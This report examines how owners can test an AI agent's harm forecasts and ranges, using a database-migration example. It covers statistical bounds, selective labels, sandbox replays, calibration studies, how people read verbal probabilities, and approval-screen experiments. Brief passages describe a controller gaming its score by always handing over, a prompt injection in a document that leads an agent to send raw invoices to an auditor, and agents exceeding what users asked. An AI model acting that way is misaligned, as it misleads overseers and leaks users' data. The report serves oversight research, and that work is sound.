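In this example, the program finds nothing wrong the next morning. More than three weeks later, a customer asks about a missing order, and the specialist discovers that the program never checked the archived orders. An audit that closed on 4 March would have counted the migration as harmless. The owner also has to keep the old database until 2 May, because without it nobody could prove that the 340 records existed.

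When calculating a harm rate, the owner should include only migrations whose final judging date has passed. Counting newer ones as harmless would make the rate too low, while counting them only if harm has already appeared would make it too high.

The definition of the event must also specify which causes count. Records might disappear because of a disk failure unrelated to the agent. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at Meta trace each severe incident to its cause. This is slow work, but without it an audit may count an unrelated failure against a forecast.

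The record should also include when any harm occurred. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how far an organisation can use old logs to predict the effect of a stricter safety gate, a rule that stops an agent when an action looks too risky. Suppose a gate would have stopped a past run at its third step. It would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second, and a log that records only "harm occurred" can't distinguish the two cases. In their tests, leaving out the timing multiplied the highest harm rate compatible with the evidence by up to 2.5.

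### What a clean record proves

If each action independently has a chance ε of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n actions is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

After n actions without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate, ε, is about 3/n when ε is small, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Supporting the claim that harm occurs less than once in 1,000 actions therefore takes about 3,000 harmless actions. A team that ran one migration every night would need more than eight years to reach that number. One harmful action among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

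*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to a system that stops asking for approval of a type of action after a set number of clean runs, ten by default.

| Harm rate to rule out | Harmless actions needed |
|---|---|
| 25.9% | 10 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten clean runs can't rule out a harm rate of one in four, but the chance that the eleventh run causes harm may be lower. If every harm rate seemed equally likely at the start, that chance would be 1 in 12. The system always requires approval for 13 types of action, such as deleting a code repository, because they can't be undone, however clean the record.

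Even at 0.5% per action, 1,000 independent actions have a 99.3% chance of causing harm at least once.

An agent's forecasts usually vary from one action to the next, so the owner can compare their sum with the number of harmful outcomes. If the forecasts for 1,000 migrations add up to 8, the owner should expect about eight migrations to lose records. A record with no harm suggests that the forecasts are too high only once they add up to about 3, since the chance of no harm would then be 5% if they were accurate. An owner can find out that an agent is far too optimistic much sooner than that it is right, because a single loss can discredit low forecasts. For example, if an agent correctly gives each of 50 migrations a 0.1% chance of losing records, the chance of any loss is only 4.9%.

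None of these calculations identifies kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing. Testers update an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a type of unsafe failure they haven't seen, and they stop when the bound falls below a chosen limit. The simplest form of the method assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same source as real inputs.

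### Why 3,000 actions may count as a few hundred

Actions within one task are rarely independent, since one mistaken belief can affect every step. Statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For n actions in tasks of m actions each, with a correlation r between the outcomes within a task, a common formula is

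effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 150 tasks of 20 actions each and a correlation of 0.5 between actions within each task, 3,000 actions provide about as much information as 286 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate is then roughly 1%, ten times what the owner would get by treating all 3,000 as independent. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, found that a correction of this kind made confidence intervals considerably more reliable on real monitoring data. It is simpler to use one action from each task, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested CASEL's threshold for running actions directly.

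Copies of one model also share blind spots. Three thousand migrations of databases without accented names don't show how the model handles accented names, however many copies ran them. If the 3,000 runs were 300 attempts at each of ten databases, and repeated attempts always ended the same way, they would count as only ten trials. A new version of the model may have different blind spots, so the count of trials should start again.

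Published safety results have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that one OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and that an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used as a count of independent trials. A 0% failure rate reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures.

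How many further attempts testers can allow also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that could do harm only by completing four stages in order. Testers start it ten times at each stage, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing all four stages is at most 1%. On this record, they can allow 169 further attempts at a stage if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

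Even those figures assume that no hidden cause links the stages. Suppose a task has two stages, and the agent passes both if it has a stolen password and neither if it doesn't. If it has the password 10% of the time, tests of each stage would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of passing both stages, but the real chance is 10%.

### Actions that never ran

The owner sees outcomes only for the actions the agent carries out. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 migrations. The owner approves 950, and two of them lose records. The owner refuses the other 50 because the agent gave them an average 20% chance of losing records. If those forecasts were right, about ten of the 50 would have lost records, but the owner has no outcomes to check this against, and the true number could be anything from 0 to 50. If all 1,000 migrations had gone ahead, then, anywhere from 0.2%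 to 5.2% could have lost records, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was suitably cautious or far too cautious.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. As *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains, a system that learns from its own record can't correct its mistakes about the actions it blocks, because it never sees their results. The approved migrations are probably also easier than the refused ones, so an agent that forecasts the approved ones well may forecast the refused ones less well.

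Human review also distorts the record. If a careful reviewer rejects the dangerous actions and the remaining ones cause no harm, the clean record is partly due to the reviewer. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* acknowledges that the harm rate under review can't show what the rate would be without review, which an owner needs to know before removing the reviewer.

### Partial remedies

The owner can run the refused actions in a sandbox. *AGENT-RISK* considered two gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. The 7,200 logged runs contained no refusals, so the researchers couldn't tell from them what agents do after one, or whether either gate was safe enough. They restored saved copies of the system at the points where each gate would have refused a command, and let the agent continue. For both gates, this led to the same decision as a live test, with about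 half as many calls to the agent.

The replay's estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the harm rates in live runs. That was accurate enough for those decisions, but a 1.5-point error is 15 times the harm rate of an action that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts. Zhao and colleagues also show that if 10% of runs need a replay, and imperfect copies make replayed outcomes differ from real ones by up to 5 percentage points, the overall estimate can be off by half a point. Replays gave wrong predictions when agents started in a clean workspace instead of the shared one they would use, and when the agents knew about the gate.

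Replays also have to run to the end. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an experiment that copied customer-service conversations partway through, forced one action in each copy and let the conversation continue for a fixed number of turns. The scoring program accepted only conversations that had ended on their own, and handing over to a person was the only action that always ended them. A controller trained on these scores chose to hand over in all 5,681 retail decisions and all 1,090 airline decisions. Similarly, a sandbox test of a migration would miss a loss that takes weeks to appear if the test stopped an hour after the switch.

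Random review can find harm that nobody noticed among actions with low forecasts. If someone thoroughly checks a random 2% of these actions, each harmful one found represents about 50 in the whole group. But when one action in 1,000 is harmful, 200 checks find no harm about 82% of the time, and a clean result only lowers the upper bound on the harm rate to 1.5%. Assigning reviews at random also makes it possible to measure how much reviewing changes the outcome, by comparing tool calls that were reviewed with those that weren't, since chance alone decides which get a review. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) tests this use on agent benchmarks.

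Running some of the blocked actions at random would directly supply the outcomes missing from the record. In *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026), a gate decided which calls an agent should skip. On average, randomly overriding more of the gate's decisions improved predictions of which calls were useful, but the results varied a lot and the study didn't count the cost of the extra calls. As with the random choice of plans described earlier, this makes sense only when a bad result would do little harm.

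Near misses are more common than harm, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose 12 of 300 migrations lose records, but the backup restores them every time. The near-miss rate is 4%, and if the backup fails independently once in 100 times, the rate of permanent loss is about 0.04%. However, a fault that damages the database may also damage the backup, so the true rate of permanent loss could be close to 4%. Near misses also go unrecorded if staff fear blame for reporting them.

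Grouping harm by severity has a similar weakness. If an agent gives each of 500 migrations a 3% chance of losing any records and a 0.1% chance of losing nearly all of them, the owner should expect 15 migrations to lose records but only 0.5 to lose nearly all of them. The first forecast is easy to check. If 30 migrations lose records, the owner might double the forecast for near-total loss as well, but that is a guess, because small losses may come from odd name formats and large ones from deleting the wrong disk.

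### Testing intervals on real tasks

Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage on risky jobs, so the owner should calculate coverage separately for each type of task. In this example, an agent has given 90% intervals for downtime on 200 migrations. The baseline interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of downtime in earlier migrations of the same type, using only results available at the time of the forecast. Lower interval scores are better.

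| Type | Migrations | Agent's coverage | Agent's interval score | Baseline's interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 160 | 95% | 20 | 40 |
| Complex | 40 | 70% | 220 | 190 |
| All | 200 | 90% | 60 | 70 |

The agent has exactly the right coverage overall and beats the baseline. But for complex migrations, where a wrong interval does the most harm, the owner would do better using past results than the agent's forecasts. The shortfall in coverage is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error for 40 independent forecasts is under 5 points.

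Forecasts of extreme harm should be reported separately, because averaging them with the rest would let one loss of two million records determine the whole score. A useful report would give the number of forecasts and list the size of every loss that exceeded the stated quantile. If an agent states a correct 99.5% quantile for lost records before each of 200 migrations, losses should exceed it once on average, and there is a 37% chance that none will. It takes 598 migrations with no loss above the quantile to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the quantile is high enough.

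### Tests of harm forecasts so far

No published benchmark or deployment study appears to compare the probability or size of harm that an agent states before acting with the harm that follows. The closest studies test yes-or-no warnings, separate risk models, or rankings.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave seven models recorded runs of office workflows and household tasks and asked them whether an upcoming action would break a safety rule. As the models predicted further ahead, their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high, but several caught a much smaller share of the violations. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if 5% of actions break a rule, a model that always predicts safety is right 95% of the time without catching any violations.

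The same study shows why an owner can't judge forecasts by whether they make an agent safer. The researchers used a model's warnings to block actions by Qwen3.5-27B, then replaced the warnings with their opposites.

| Warnings | Safety score (0–100) | Task completion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The model's own | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| From running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

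The agent got its best safety score with the reversed warnings because it did so little. Even the sandbox results didn't prevent later violations, since an action can be harmless by itself and still lead to a harmful one.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a model separate from the agent to calculate the chance that a run will stay safe. The model is based on counts of how often agents moved between situations such as "stove on, agent in another room". In a driving simulator, the system warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. In household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. These results measure how useful the warnings were, not whether harm occurred in 10% of the runs forecast to have a 10% chance of it.

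Hossain and colleagues checked NEXUS's calibration and found an error of only 0.013, but they compared its risk scores with "safe" and "unsafe" labels on artificial plans that nobody carried out. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked panels of language models for ranges estimating how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks. The ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

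The best evidence from real use comes from Meta, where Abreu and colleagues tested risk scores on 181,052 software changes from July to October 2023. Of these, 305 caused severe incidents. The 10% of changes that a fine-tuned language model scored as riskiest included 42.3% of the incidents, compared with 27.9% for the simpler statistical model Meta was using. Even so, only about one in 140 of the changes the language model flagged caused an incident, against one in 930 of the others. The scores are good for deciding what to check first, but they aren't probabilities, partly because the researchers trained the model on data in which one change in six had caused an incident.

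At Prime Video, about 5% of changes have caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that a risk model caught 78.8% of the harmful changes in 2024 production data and that 92.6% of its warnings were correct. The 92.6% figure depends on how common incidents were in the test data. If half of the test changes had caused incidents, only about 40% of the same model's warnings would be correct in a setting where 5% of changes do.

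Developers could run the missing test on the faulty database copies described earlier as a way to train the agent. If 10% of 300 independent migrations lost records, developers would have about 30 losses to compare with the agent's forecasts, and the standard error of the loss rate would be under 2 percentage points. This would show whether the agent recognises dangerous migrations and whether about 10% of the migrations it gives a 10% chance of losing records actually do, but not whether it is right when it gives a real migration a chance of 1 in 1,000.

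## How people use a number, a range or words

An accurate range can still lead to worse decisions than a single figure if readers misunderstand it or stop trusting whoever gave it. Experiments on people are therefore needed to test whether principals decide better with ranges. Much of the evidence is older than AI agents and comes from official statistics, weather forecasts and general-knowledge questions.

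### Trust in a figure that comes with a range

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people distrust a statistic. In the first of five experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group read, for example, that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the first group, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning.

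Across four pooled experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust.

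The pooled figure is for ranges that came with a central estimate. When people saw only "between 17,000 and 215,000", their trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Halving or doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A shop owner who sees "12 to 45 minutes" might not know whether that is unusually wide for a migration estimate.

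These experiments measured trust in facts about the past and present, and nobody had to make a decision. Greater trust is also not always better, because an owner should rely less on a forecast with little evidence behind it.

### Decisions about icy roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested decisions directly in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, and LeClerc (2014) describes the experiments in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played a game in which they looked after a town's roads for 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore costs less on average when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%.

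Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, and others saw a computer's recommendation, which always followed the 17% rule.

| Added to the temperature | Average daily loss compared with the best choices | Trust in the forecast (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
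| Chance of freezing, as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. The recommendation made no statistically significant difference to their losses, although always following it would have matched the best choices. In a second experiment, explaining the recommendation didn't help either. These results are good evidence for telling an owner the odds instead of just "I recommend going ahead". None of the students saw a range, so the results don't show whether ranges help.

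The figures in the table come from students who played with the more accurate temperature forecasts first. Students who started with forecasts whose errors were twice as large did not benefit from seeing the chance of freezing, even though the stated chances were reliable throughout. Similarly, an owner whose first few migrations go badly might ignore an agent's later forecasts, even if they are good.

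Few students worked out the right threshold. Of the 155 who saw a chance of freezing, only two reported comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Among those who reported a cut-off, the average was 31% for students shown percentages and 27% for students shown days out of 100. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

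For the migration that gains $10,000 or loses $90,000, the owner should refuse when the chance of failure is above 10%. An owner who made the same proportional mistake as the students who saw percentages would accept a chance of up to about 18%. At 18%, approving the migration loses $8,000 on average. The agent could help by stating the threshold next to the forecast: "There is a 12% chance of failure. With the costs you gave me, approval is worthwhile only below 10%."

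In a third experiment, students who saw both the chance of freezing and the recommendation lost $67 to $87 less per day than those who saw only the temperature. But they still left the roads unsalted more than half the time when the chance was just above the threshold. LeClerc didn't compare the combination with the chance alone in the same experiment.

### A narrow range that misses

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied which estimates people prefer to receive. In one question, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", knowing that the correct answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the answer. They concluded that people accept some error in exchange for a more informative estimate.

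Preferring a narrow range that misses the true value to a wide one that contains it can be reasonable. The interval score adds a range's width to a penalty for any miss, and lower scores are better. Here the narrow range is 10 wide and misses by 9, while the wide one is 250 wide. If both are 90% intervals, each unit of a miss adds 20 points, so the narrow range wins with 190 against 250. If they are 95% intervals, each unit adds 40 points and the narrow range loses with 370 against 250. The respondents were not told the confidence level. An owner comparing two downtime ranges needs to know whether they are 90% or 99% ranges.

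An owner sees immediately how precise a range is but learns only later whether it was right. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggest that this delay encourages people to give estimates that are too precise. When they asked 43 people for 95% intervals, only 43% of the intervals contained the answer. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) adds that wide ranges may look better in retrospect because they can account for more outcomes. Training agents on ratings that users gave before the outcome was known might therefore teach the agents to give ranges that are too narrow. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it by collecting ratings both before and after the outcome.

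### What "likely" means

Agents often describe risks in words, and people read the same word very differently. In their review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report that people use "possible" for chances between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the consequences. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. An owner might similarly read more risk into "data loss is possible" than into "a delay is possible".

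Some organisations define the terms they use for uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the US intelligence agencies both do this, but their definitions differ.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

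A 15% chance of losing records is "unlikely" on the first scale and "very unlikely" on the second, so an agent that uses these words also has to give the number. Both organisations separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence. An agent could do the same by writing, "Losing records is unlikely (15%), but I have low confidence in that figure because I haven't inspected the archived orders."

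Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 expressions, such as "likely", conveys and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave them higher probabilities. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models.

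If an agent uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance, an owner who reads "data loss is unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the agent meant. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain, because the human figures are decades old and the models were tested on each expression without context.

Petridis and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a model turns a number into words. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then separately asked the model to turn that phrase back into a number. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and almost 28 for Llama 3 8B, which was worse than the error of about 25 points from always answering 50%. Even a 4.5-point error could push a forecast across a 90% approval threshold, and an owner can avoid this error by asking the agent for the number.

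An owner whose agent gives only verbal forecasts could use its record to work out what its words mean. If 30 of the 50 migrations it called "likely to succeed" did succeed, its "likely" means about 60%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, developed a more elaborate version of this method. They started with the values people assign to 115 expressions, then learned a value for each from how often a model's answers were correct when it used that expression. They found that models often use words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do.

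### When people see an AI system's confidence

Confidence figures change which advice people accept but don't always improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI system were also hard for them. In another study, hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

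A low forecast may be more useful to the shop owner than it was to these participants, because the owner can refuse the migration and keep the old server. Someone who rejects an AI system's answer still has to find a better one.

People may rely more on an agent's record than on its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people had observed affected acceptance more than the system's stated confidence did. This is a reason for an agent to put "36 of 40 similar migrations succeeded" next to its forecast, although reading about a record may have less effect than seeing the successes.

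Explanations have often helped less than hoped. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by always following it. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of an AI system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. Average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, at 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7.

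*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that people make better decisions with a point estimate and a range than with the point estimate alone. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, people answered questions with AI help, and the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer.

### What to show on an approval screen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied people approving an agent's actions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

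Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
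| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw more evidence approved far fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long. Stating the consequence as well seems to have reduced unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment. This is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. None of the screens included a probability, so the study shows the value of describing what will happen but does not test formats for stating the odds.

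People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided on actions as they came up approved 40.3% of those that overreached. Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than decisions made as actions came up.

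### When requests are frequent

Even a well-designed forecast is useless if the owner doesn't read it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers of its programming agent. Partway through a session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

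Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the shop owner. But other evidence also suggests that people stop reading frequent requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80, actions ran without a request because users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

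The CASEL formula described earlier relies on the assumption that human approval lets only 4% of failures through. If approvers let through 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, the cost of approval for deleting the old database rises from 0.061 to 0.209, which is higher than the 0.180 for having no check. Approval beats verification only if the approver catches at least about 77% of failures.

Asking less often might make people more attentive. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

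*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit or fatigue. The study suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings for harm that is hard to undo.

### Four formats for the database

An agent that estimates a 2% chance of losing a few hundred records and a 1% chance of losing nearly all of them could tell the owner these odds in several ways.

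| Format | Message | Supported by experiments | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | "There is a 1% chance of losing nearly all the records." | People made better decisions about salting roads with a probability | Owners will also make better decisions about an agent's actions |
| Interval | "The shop will be offline for about 25 minutes, with a 90% chance of 12 to 45." | A range around a central figure costs little trust | Owners will choose better closing times |
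| Upper bound on harm | "There is a 99% chance of losing no more than a few hundred records." | No direct test in the studies above | Owners will pay more attention to serious harm |
| Words with a number | "Losing nearly all the records is very unlikely (1%)." | Words alone mean different things to different people | Owners will go by the number and not the word |

The first and third messages come from the same forecast, but the upper bound sounds much more reassuring. Such differences in wording can change decisions. LeClerc recounts an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. An owner who reads the upper bound may not think about the remaining 1%, so the agent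 should say what could happen in those cases.

A company could compare the formats by showing its staff forecasts for past migrations and calculating how much money their decisions would have gained or lost. The test would need to be large. Even if every decision were independent, researchers would need about 450 unsafe requests for each format, rather than the 120 Hossain and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the last two approval screens.
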